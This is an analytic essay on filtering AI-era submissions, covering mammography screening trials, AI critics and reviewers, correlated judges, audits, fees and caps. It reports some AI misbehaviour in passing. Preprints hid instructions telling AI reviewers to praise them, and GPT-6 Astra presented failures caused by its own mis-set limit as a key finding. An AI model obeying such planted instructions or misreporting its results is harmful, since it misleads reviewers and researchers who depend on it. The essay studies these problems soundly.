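A proof checker such as Lean saves the most reading when most candidate proofs are wrong. If 1% of 1,000 proofs are correct, Lean leaves ten for people to read. If 90% are correct, it leaves 900. As AI gets better at mathematics, checking rules out a smaller share of proofs, and readers need another way to choose which to read. The maintainers of curl had a similar experience when they began to receive better bug reports, because real flaws took more work than false ones.

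Importance is harder to check than correctness because it depends on what other people will do with a result. A theorem may matter because it settles an old question, explains something puzzling, or offers a method that works elsewhere, and some of this takes years to emerge. Experts can make a reasonable guess, and AI may learn to predict their guesses, but neither can quickly test whether the guess was right.

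Machines can't check most research outside mathematics the way they can check a proof. Software can recompute a paper's statistics from its data, but it can't establish from the paper alone that someone ran the experiment properly or measured the right thing. Reviewers in those fields still have to judge both correctness and importance, often in the same few hours. Reviewers in mathematics can increasingly leave the steps of a proof to a machine and spend their time on what the theorem means, whether it is new and whether it deserves other people's attention.

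## Using AI to filter for human reviewers

Lean can take over part of a referee's work because it almost never makes a mistake when checking a proof. In most other fields, the only software that could help is an AI model that does make mistakes, so its value depends on which job it does. It can rank items so that people spend their time where it matters most, point out possible flaws in an item a person is reviewing, or decide by itself what to accept.

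| Role of the AI | Human time it saves | Error it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking items | People read low-ranked items less closely, or not at all | An important item with a low rank gets too little attention |
| Pointing out flaws | People find some faults faster | People spend time on false alarms and look less closely where the AI found nothing |
| Deciding alone | People don't read the item | Nobody notices a mistake unless someone checks later |

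These roles can overlap in practice. If busy reviewers read only the lines an AI has flagged, they are in effect letting the AI approve the rest.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence that AI can save experts' time without lowering quality comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either double reading or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI was used and what the radiologists found.

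In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Mammograms that scored 10 (7.2% of the group) each went to two radiologists, and nearly all the others went to one. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to turn on the marks only after reading the image themselves.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
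|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

In one trial, radiologists with AI support did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The time saved may differ from 44%, because the trial counted readings rather than minutes.

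The interval cancers in the last row of the table come from the trial's final results, reported in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Interval cancers appear after a clear screening result and before the next screening, so they include cancers that the radiologists missed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes a 12% reduction, but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. That range rules out an increase of more than 20%, which was the trial's aim.

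AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so the standard group probably still had dozens that nobody had found by the next screening. Finding those early helps if they would have become dangerous, but only leads to unnecessary treatment for any that would never have caused harm. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, and both groups had the same number of low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which is reassuring. But as Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women received unnecessary treatment.

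### Why AI support worked in MASAI

In breast screening, biopsies and a cancer registry eventually show which women had cancer, so researchers can test software against diagnoses instead of other readers' opinions. The trial also used one type of mammography machine and one version of the software throughout, so the task stayed the same. Unlike spammers, tumours don't adapt to get past the software.

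Radiologists still made every decision to recall a woman. The software labelled 1.2% of mammograms as extra high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of these women. Without that human check, false alarms would have risen sharply. Every mammogram also had at least one human reader, so a radiologist could still catch a cancer that the software scored low, though without a second reading.

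Showing radiologists the risk score may have helped too. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and a high score meant that cancer was much more likely than usual. Hernström and colleagues showed the scores partly for this reason. They note that two earlier studies, which combined AI with human reading in other ways, found only 4 to 5% more cancers than double reading. Those studies also used different software, which could explain the smaller increase. MASAI changed the number of readers and added the scores and marks at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed.

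### What may not transfer

MASAI took place in one country with mostly experienced radiologists. Studies elsewhere found similar results, but they did not use random assignment. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark's programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings while radiologists' workload fell by a third. The review also reports a rise from 5.7 to 6.7 per 1,000 in a German study of 463,094 women.

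A harder problem is that nearly all of MASAI's saving came from dropping a second reading. One of the radiologists commenting on the trial in Diagnostic Imaging (2026) doubted that its results apply to the United States, where a single radiologist typically reads each mammogram. Most code changes and social media posts also get no more than one human reviewer. AI can save a comparable share of that work only by replacing the sole human check, and MASAI didn't test that.

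A mammogram from 2026 looks much like one from 2021, but the code and papers that AI writes change with every new model. A filter that worked on last year's output may therefore miss mistakes in this year's.

### When AI decides alone

Some medical studies have tested AI without a human reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone detected 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, with a plausible range of 93% to 104%. Two radiologists still met to review suspicious cases, so the AI's decision was final only for the women it cleared.

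Sánchez describes a trial of software that screens people with diabetes for eye damage without a specialist checking the results. Among 900 people, it detected 87.2% of those with eye damage and cleared 90.7% of those without it. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 patients had eye damage, the software would refer 171 people to a specialist, including 87 with eye damage, and wrongly clear 13. Specialists would do 829 fewer examinations than if they examined everyone, but more cases would probably be missed. Where specialists are scarce, the realistic alternative may be no screening at all, which would leave those 87 people undiagnosed.

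The permission requests described earlier are a similar case outside medicine. Anthropic's automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did, so requiring a human decision would have let more of them through.

### Removing weak ideas before experts read them

Companies that run idea contests can receive thousands of entries. *Smarter Idea Selection* (Bell, Pescher and colleagues, 2026) tested software filters on 4,191 ideas from 21 contests. The best filter measured how much an idea's wording differed from the words common in its contest, since vague or off-topic entries tend to use unusual words. It removed 44% of the ideas but only 14% of the good ones. A more cautious version removed 21% of the ideas without losing any winners.

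Whether losing 14% of the good ideas is acceptable depends on what the experts do with the time they save. Suppose a contest receives 3,000 ideas, 150 of them good, and hurried experts recognise 70% of the good ones, or 105. The filter leaves 1,680 ideas, of which 129 are good. With the same total hours, the experts can spend 79% more time on each idea. They will find more good ideas than they would without the filter if the extra time lets them recognise more than 81% of the 129.

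A "good" idea in this study was one that the contest had shortlisted. The filter therefore predicts what experts will like, and reviewers' scores for research proposals were poor predictors of how the projects went. An original idea may also need unusual words, so Bell and colleagues recommend removing fewer ideas in new fields. The filter could also become less useful as more people write entries with AI, which can easily phrase a weak idea in the contest's usual vocabulary.

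With this filter, unlike MASAI, no human reads the items ranked low. An organisation won't learn what it lost unless someone reads a few of them.

### Choosing from a long list

A quick way to filter with a language model is to paste in all the candidates and ask for the best, but this works less well as the list grows. Lo (2026), in *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, gave language models lists of New York apartments and asked them to recommend some for a renter. When the renter's priority was low rent and every listing met the other requirements, 93.7% of answers included the cheapest apartment with lists of ten, but only 53.5% did with lists of 80.

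Some decline is unavoidable as the list grows, because an answer has room for only a few listings. Five apartments picked at random would include the cheapest 50% of the time from a list of ten and 6% from a list of 80. The models did far better than that, but a spreadsheet would do the same task perfectly. The average recommendation cost $111 a month more than the cheapest suitable options with ten listings and $419 more with 80. More precise instructions to put rent first made almost no difference.

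Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, found a similar decline on tasks with one correct answer among 5 to 160 options, such as choosing a diagnosis. Adding thousands of words of irrelevant text hurt performance much less than adding options, so prompt length doesn't explain the decline. Models increasingly favoured options near the start of the list, and a correct answer near the end was less likely to displace an early favourite.

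Lin and colleagues found that two remedies each raised a small 2024 model's accuracy by about 20 percentage points on lists of 160 options. One splits the list into small groups and compares the winners. The other repeats the question with the options in different orders and combines the answers. Both require more computing, and newer models may gain less from them. Scoring each item separately, as MASAI's software did, avoids the problem of list length. Ordinary software should handle sorting by a criterion as simple as rent.

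### AI critics

An AI critic lists possible faults in an item for a person to check. In 2024, OpenAI trained one, called CriticGPT, to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted bugs into code and described them, which gave the critic examples with known answers. CriticGPT caught more bugs than people paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false reports. As in the MASAI trial, people helped partly by rejecting false alarms.

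Sánchez reports a randomized trial of a similar colonoscopy tool, which highlights possible growths on the screen while the doctor moves the camera. Doctors using it found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it. The gain was mostly in small adenomas, and the trial didn't measure whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

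Relying on a critic may also weaken people's own skill. In another colonoscopy study, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted AI, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it afterwards. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but if the effect is real, reviewers gradually become less able to notice what the critic misses.

AI critics have since been used in peer review. In a randomized experiment at the ICLR 2025 machine learning conference, reviewers received AI feedback on more than 20,000 reviews, which flagged problems such as criticisms too vague to act on. About 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews. They therefore found some of the comments worth acting on, but the revision rate doesn't measure whether the conference accepted better papers as a result.

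Even an accurate critic can add to reviewers' work. Anthropic's scanning service, for example, was usually right about curl, but most of the problems it reported were minor, and the maintainers still had to assess them all. To save reviewers time, a critic has to separate the important flaws from the minor ones.

### AI peer reviewers

The AAAI conference, which nearly tripled its committee for 2026, also gave each paper that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review. In a survey, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above human ones for technical accuracy. People may be good judges of whether a review makes specific, correct points, but the survey couldn't show whether a review's overall verdict on a paper was right.

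Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) argue in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* that nobody can settle that question at the time of review. They asked whether reviewers could reliably assess ten common criteria, drawn from the guidelines of 13 conferences and journals, before the decision. They concluded that this was largely possible for only one criterion (complete reporting), partly possible for five (including technical soundness), and not possible for four (including novelty and importance). AI reviewers learn from past human reviews, so they may learn reviewers' habits along with their expertise.

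This argument applies equally to human reviewers, as Wang and colleagues accept. It means a conference would struggle to prove that AI reviewers were better, though it gives no reason to think they are worse. A safer use of AI is to look for missing details and errors that a person can confirm.

Authors can also try to fool an AI reviewer. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints with hidden instructions, some in white text, telling AI systems to give a positive review. Software can strip out hidden text, but a simpler method breaks no obvious rule. Authors can run their drafts past the same model, revise until it approves one, and show the conference only that draft. This is best-of-n selection with the author choosing n. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of approval on each try and the tries are independent, there is a 65% chance that the model will approve at least one of ten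 drafts.

### When two judges make the same mistakes

A second judge helps most if it catches what the first one misses. Take the reviewer from the first section, who rejects 10% of good patches and accepts 20% of bad ones, when 300 of 1,000 patches are good. Now add a second judge with the same error rates, and accept a patch only if both approve it. If p is the chance that each judge accepts a bad patch and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept it is

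p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 20%, this is 4% if the errors are independent, 12% if the correlation is 0.5, and 20% if the judges always make the same mistakes. The table uses the same formula for good patches that both judges reject.

| | Good patches accepted | Bad patches accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 270 | 140 | 66% |
| Two judges, correlation 0.5 | 257 | 84 | 75% |
| Two judges, independent errors | 243 | 28 | 90% |

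Precision here is the share of accepted patches that are good. If the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second judge removes 56 bad patches, instead of the 112 it would remove if their errors were independent. Adding more judges of the same kind may not help. If 10% of bad patches contain a fault that no current model can detect, a hundred models will approve all of those patches.

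A model is especially likely to miss errors in its own work, because whatever led it to write a faulty line may also make the line look correct. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. Using a model with that preference as a filter will do harm wherever human and AI work compete for the same reviewers' time.

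Using a model from another company may help less than it seems. In Lo's apartment study, three models from OpenAI and Anthropic recommended apartments that cost, on average, $699 to $702 a month more than the cheapest suitable ones. The similar averages suggest a shared weakness, though the models may have overlooked different apartments. An organisation can measure the overlap directly by giving both judges the same items with known faults and counting the faults both miss.

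The formula also applies when the second judge is a person. Human reviewers who work independently probably make different mistakes from a model. If they see its verdict first, they tend to defer to it, and the errors become correlated. In MASAI, radiologists partly avoided this by reading each image before turning on the AI's marks.

### Choosing experiments better than experts

So far, the goal for AI filters has been to match human judgment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether AI can choose which experiments to run better than people can. Computing time limits AI research much as reviewers' time limits review, so good researchers use it for the experiments they will learn the most from.

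The test had eight tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data or training a small language model. The person or model being tested proposed experiments one at a time, and a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results, so programming skill mattered little. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful AI chip. At least two experts from a pool of 24 tried each task without AI help in designing experiments, and the best attempt on each task became the standard.

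Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the chip time to reach the same score. An attempt cost about $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, and the difference was mostly the expert's pay.

Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI auditor to look for cheating and checked everything it flagged. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from four leading models. But it itself ran on Opus 5.5, and checking its flags can't reveal cheating it overlooked.

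The tasks favoured quick learning because each experiment that produced a solution also produced a score, usually within minutes. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, on four of the tasks. Its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, although the experts could still see their scores. With only four tasks, the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Models were also worse than the experts at telling real improvements from random variation. The strongest experts first repeated the same experiment to measure how much its scores varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn examined contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the experts' solutions.

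### Judging work without a score

Epoch AI's results were much less favourable. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had models do the group's own tasks, such as planning research and designing charts, and graded that work by Epoch's standards for employees. In October, the best models met 65% of the requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, and presented these failures as a key finding about the models under test. Newer models did better in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but Hong found that none met the employee standard on any task.

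TasteVal measures how quickly a model improves with feedback, since the model can make a poor choice, see a low score and try something else. On Epoch's tasks, the model has to recognise for itself whether its work is good enough, and a person grades only what it hands in. TasteVal compares the model's speed with an expert's, whereas Epoch's graders judge whether the work is fit to use, and one serious flaw can make it unfit. Both tests revealed the same weakness, since GPT-6 Astra's false finding and Fable 5.1's failure to repeat experiments are errors in deciding what a result means.

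A third test is closer to what a filter for research would do. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, and most models did little better than chance. Researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time, even though the test included only pairs with a clear difference in scores.

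In this test, the right answer is whatever the researchers preferred, so a model that judged proposals better than they did would lose marks for disagreeing. TASTE can show that models don't yet share experts' preferences, but it can't show whose choices would lead to better research. Finding that out would require carrying out the proposals each side prefers and comparing the results.

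## Checking samples, requiring proof and limiting submissions

When neither people nor AI can judge every item well, an organisation can check a random sample carefully, make submitters prove their claims, or accept fewer submissions. None of these requires better judgment, but each depends on something else that may be missing.

### What a random sample can show

In a random audit, someone picks items by chance after the usual review and examines them as closely as the task deserves. If a share b of the items is bad, the chance that n checks include at least one bad item is

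1 − (1 − b)ⁿ

If 1% of items are bad, an auditor who checks 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one bad item. The formula doesn't include the total number of items, so an organisation learns as much from 300 checks whether it has 100,000 items or a million. If all 300 are good, it can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the total is bad. More generally, after n checks with no bad items, that limit is about 3/n. This assumes that the auditor recognises every bad item. If 1% of items are bad and the auditor recognises only half of them, the chance of finding one in 300 checks falls to 78%.

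An audit estimates an error rate but leaves nearly all the errors in place. If 1,000 of 100,000 items are bad, checking 300 finds about three. The rest stay in use unless the organisation acts on the result, for example by sending a whole batch back. Audits can also deter careless work, but only with large penalties. Someone who gains $10 by skipping a check and has a 1% chance of being audited has a financial reason to do the check only if the penalty is above $1,000.

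Random sampling is poor at catching rare disasters. Suppose ten of the 100,000 items would each do enormous damage. A random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including at least one of them, and raising that chance to 95% would require checking about 26,000 items.

Risk-weighted sampling helps if there is a way to predict which items are dangerous. Suppose eight of the ten dangerous items are among the 1,000 that software ranks as riskiest. An auditor who spends 250 checks on those 1,000 and 50 on the rest has a 90% chance of finding at least one. To estimate the overall error rate, the auditor must count each bad item from the risky group as four and each one from the rest as 1,980, because each check represents that many items. The estimate for the low-ranked items is therefore very rough. If the ranking is wrong about which items are dangerous, 50 checks are unlikely to reveal it.

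Naito also recommends planting known errors to check whether reviewers are catching fewer than before. This works even when real errors are rare. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 67% and 89%, provided the planted errors resemble real ones.

### When submitters supply the proof

Another way to save reviewers' time is to make the submitter do the time-consuming part. Google's reward programme for security flaws in its Chrome browser now favours short reports built around a reproducer, a file or script that triggers the bug, according to SecurityWeek. Google's reason was that AI had made long write-ups effortless. Chromium's *Shepherding AI Reports*, a guide for the staff who handle such reports, warns that AI-written reports often bury the vital information and cite bogus references.

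Proof saves time if reviewers can check it quickly and it eliminates many bad submissions. Suppose 100 reports take two hours each to review, for a total of 200 hours. If running a reproducer takes five minutes per report and eliminates 70 of them, and the other 30 then take 90 minutes each, the total falls to about 53 hours. If the proof instead takes an hour to read and eliminates only 20 reports, and the other 80 take 90 minutes each, the total rises to 220 hours.

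A Lean proof is quick to check and very hard to fake. A reproducer is nearly as good for showing that a program crashes, but someone still has to decide whether an attacker could exploit the crash.

Tests that an AI wrote for its own code are much weaker evidence. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of $50 or more, but the AI's code requires more than $50. If the AI bases its test on the code, the test will check that a $50 order is charged for delivery, and it will pass. To notice the mistake, a reviewer has to compare the test with the shop's rule, which is much of the work of reviewing the code. For a bug fix, a reviewer can ask for a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. A computer can confirm both results, though the test may still check the wrong thing.

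A submitter can also supply the fix. Google has connected its bug-finding service for open-source software to an AI agent that writes a patch for each problem. Maintainers no longer have to write the patch, but they still have to review it. Another Google reward programme now requires either an automated reproduction or a patch that the project has already merged for some types of report (CSO Online, 2026). A merged patch is good evidence because a maintainer has accepted it, but requiring one doesn't spare the maintainer the work of reviewing it.

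A post from the Eclipse Foundation argues that people who find bugs with AI should submit their prompt, since the report is often just the agent's summary. The prompt would show maintainers what the agent was looking for, but running it again takes time and may give a different answer.

*Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) proposes a similar division of work for research. Authors would submit a 1,500-word brief and an appendix of any length. AI models would check the experimental record in the appendix, and people would judge whether the work was worthwhile. This would save a lot of reading, but a model can't tell from a consistent record whether somebody invented the data.

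Demanding proof excludes people who have noticed a real problem but can't demonstrate it, such as a user who sees another customer's data once and can't make it happen again.

### Effort as a filter

Before AI, the effort of writing something limited how much people sent. In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, Narayanan lists 50 examples, including grant proposals, insurance claims and letters to politicians, and grades the evidence that AI has made each one easy to produce. Some of that evidence is weak or comes from companies with something to sell. Because Narayanan was looking for cases that fit the pattern, the list is better evidence of how far the problem could spread than of how common it is.

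Requiring effort improves selection only if it discourages bad submissions more than good ones. Economists call this signalling. Suppose a well-tailored job application raises any worker's expected earnings by $15. If writing it takes $10 worth of an able worker's time and $20 worth of a less able worker's, only the able worker writes one, and employers can use it to identify able workers. If AI cuts the cost to $1 for both, both write one and employers can no longer use it to tell them apart.

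*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) reports this pattern on Freelancer.com, where programmers apply for short jobs. Before language models became common, tailoring an application one standard deviation more closely to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less. Afterwards, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. In a simulated market without this signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

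Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened when the same site introduced an AI writing tool. The correlation between tailoring and hearing back from an employer fell by 52%, while the correlation between reputation scores and hearing back rose by 22%. They found no change in overall hiring or job completion, so the damage may be smaller than in the simulation, or slower to appear. But reputation may be a poor replacement for tailoring. Galdin and Silbert estimate that workers' visible characteristics, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. Relying on reputation also makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job.

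### Replacing effort with a price

A flat fee can still screen out bad submissions if authors of good ones have more to gain. Suppose acceptance is worth $1,000, and good papers have a 50% chance of being accepted while bad ones have a 5% chance. A $100 fee then deters only authors of bad papers, provided authors know their chances. But authors also differ in how much they would gain from acceptance and how easily they can pay.

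A fee can select for claims with high stakes instead of strong ones, as it did in British employment tribunals, which hear workers' claims against employers. In 2013 the government introduced fees of £390 for simple claims and £1,200 for others, partly to deter weak cases. The UK Supreme Court, which ruled the fees unlawful in 2017, found that claims had fallen by 66 to 70% and that a smaller share of the remaining ones succeeded. Small claims fell most. A worker with a 90% chance of winning £400 in unpaid wages would win £360 on average, less than the £390 fee, while one with a 10% chance of winning £14,000 would win £1,400 on average, more than either fee. Winners could usually ask for the fee back, but many employers never paid what they owed.

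Journal fees have a similar weakness. *The Price of Submission* (Fourie, 2026) surveyed 500 economics journals and found that 113 charged for submission, typically about $143. A fee selects for the authors who most want to try that journal, and they may not have the best papers. It reduces referees' total work only if authors give up sooner or switch to journals that use fewer referees. Of the top 50 journals, 68% charged a fee, compared with 2% of the bottom 50, so an author who avoids a fee at a top journal can easily find free review at a lower-ranked one.

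The AI conference IJCAI-ECAI aimed its 2026 submission fee at people who submit several papers. Its *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) set the fee at $100 per submission, waived it if no author was on another submission, and put the proceeds toward supporting reviewers. Prolific groups bear most of the cost, but a student whose supervisor is on a second paper also has to pay. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) supports trying fees but acknowledges that even a small one can be a barrier for researchers with little funding.

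A refundable deposit should screen better than a fee, since reviewers would usually return it for serious papers. If they kept a $100 deposit for 2% of serious papers and 80% of careless ones, the expected cost would be $2 for a serious paper and $80 for a careless one. But somebody would have to decide which papers were careless, and authors would still need the $100 up front.

### Caps with measured results

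In 2015 the UK's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) limited how many grant proposals a university could submit if fewer than 20% of its earlier ones had succeeded. NERC (2021) gives results from before and after the limit.

| | July 2014 | July 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 333 | 191 |
| Weak proposals (scored 6 or below out of 10) | 183 | 65 |
| Success rate | 10% | 20% |
| Proposals from new investigators | 80 | 26 |
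| Grants to new investigators | 5 | 6 |

Weak proposals accounted for 118 of the 142 fewer submissions, so most of the drop was in proposals that reviewers rated poorly. Universities now had a reason to choose carefully, because a weak proposal took a place that a better one could have had. They began reviewing proposals internally, which moved some of the work to them. The cap may not explain the whole drop, because July 2014 was an unusually busy round and NERC lowered the maximum grant at the same time.

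New investigators submitted two-thirds fewer proposals but won about as many grants. All 20 institutions that NERC surveyed reported drawbacks, such as discouraged junior researchers and fewer adventurous proposals, but NERC found no sign that the research had become less risky.

Another British funder, EPSRC, limited submissions from applicants with poor records. Under the policy in its *Unsuccessful applicants and resubmissions*, people with at least three poorly ranked proposals and a success rate below 25% over two years could submit only one proposal the next year. Proposals fell by 35% between 2008–09 and 2009–10, but the restrictions began in April 2010. Applicants may have become more careful in advance, or a ban on resubmitting rejected proposals may explain much of the fall. Times Higher Education reports that the rule restricted only about 36 people in 2011–12, so any large effect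 must have come from deterrence. EPSRC paused the policy in 2023 while British funders aligned their rules.

Publishing rejected papers with their authors' names would also put reputations at risk. In *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), about 45% of respondents preferred to deter very poor papers this way even if it also deterred some legitimate ones, while 38% preferred not to deter the legitimate ones.

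### Why a cap may work better than a fee

*Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) compares submission caps and fees that produce the same amount of reviewing. A cap makes authors choose among their own papers, so they only need to rank them correctly. Lawford cites a survey in which authors typically gave their papers a 70% chance of acceptance when about 25% were accepted. But in another study, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted citations better than reviewers' scores did.

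Suppose each author can submit only two papers, and the quality of an author's papers is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best two of ten papers average 0.86, and the best two of 20 average 0.93. Making papers easier to write could therefore improve what reviewers see under a cap, as long as the extra papers are as good as the old ones and authors can still rank them.

A cap also gives a group with five excellent papers the same allowance as a group with none. A fee avoids this, and in Lawford's model it does better than a cap if everyone finds it equally hard to pay. But suppose paying is twice as hard for half of the authors, everyone's papers are equally good, and reviewers can handle an average of two papers per author. Once each author has eight papers, any fee high enough to limit submissions to what reviewers can handle excludes the poorer half completely.

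Caps on submissions are spreading. *The Accounting Review* now allows each author eight new submissions in two years. *California Management Review* found its caps insufficient and added a fee. Caps require reliable identity checks, because someone who reaches the limit can otherwise open another account. Those checks can exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as whistleblowers.

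### Limiting the flow without judging quality

Naito proposes a system called Flow-by-Flow for fields such as patents and court filings, where mistakes do severe harm, machines can't check the work, and anyone can submit. The system estimates how much work a submission will cause, without ever assessing whether it is right. It counts features such as claims, pages and references, divides each count by the median for the field, and multiplies the ratios, treating any below 1 as 1. In the simplest version, an application with twice the median number of claims, pages and references scores 8.

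Ordinary submissions go straight into the queue if the submitter is within a personal limit. The rest face an extra requirement, which Naito argues should take up a person's time, because people differ far more in wealth than in how many hours they have each day. In one version, the submitter has to wait at an office that checks identity. The wait is two hours multiplied by how far the score exceeds a threshold. Naito uses this version to show that such a requirement is possible and doesn't recommend it. Reviewers together work a fixed number of hours, such as 100 a week, and carry over whatever they don't finish.

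The fixed hours keep reviewers from having to rush, but the backlog can still grow without limit. Waiting is hardest for people who are disabled or live far away, while rich applicants can hire someone to wait for them. Waiting also won't deter anyone with enough to gain. If a submission is worth $10,000 and waiting costs $30 an hour, the wait would have to exceed 333 hours to deter the applicant.

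People can also adjust their submissions to suit whatever the system counts. After the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. AI makes it easier to rewrite claims this way. Because the score doesn't measure quality, a short, bad application also gets in more easily than a long, good one.

In Naito's simulation, the full system delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding review capacity alone. This result depends on assumed numbers. If applicants learn to evade the score within about six years, the full system outlasts added capacity in fewer than half of the runs, and Naito thinks they might learn within one or two years. The personal limit on submissions is more robust, and it would be enough by itself if submissions didn't become longer or harder to review.

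### Choosing between the remedies

| Remedy | What it needs | Example where this is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit | A way to find out whether an item was good | The importance of a new theorem |
| Proof from the submitter | A claim that is quick to check | The promise of a research proposal |
| Limits on submissions | Authority over submitters, and knowledge of who they are | Anonymous bug reports |

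A company that reviews its own programmers' code can check samples, require proof and limit submissions. An open-source project can ask a stranger for a way to reproduce a reported bug, but it can't easily stop that person from returning under another name. A journal can limit submissions, but it may take years to learn which papers mattered. Organisations are therefore most tempted to use limits when it is hardest to tell whether they are excluding good work. An organisation could measure what it excludes by accepting a few of those submissions at random and recording how they turn out.
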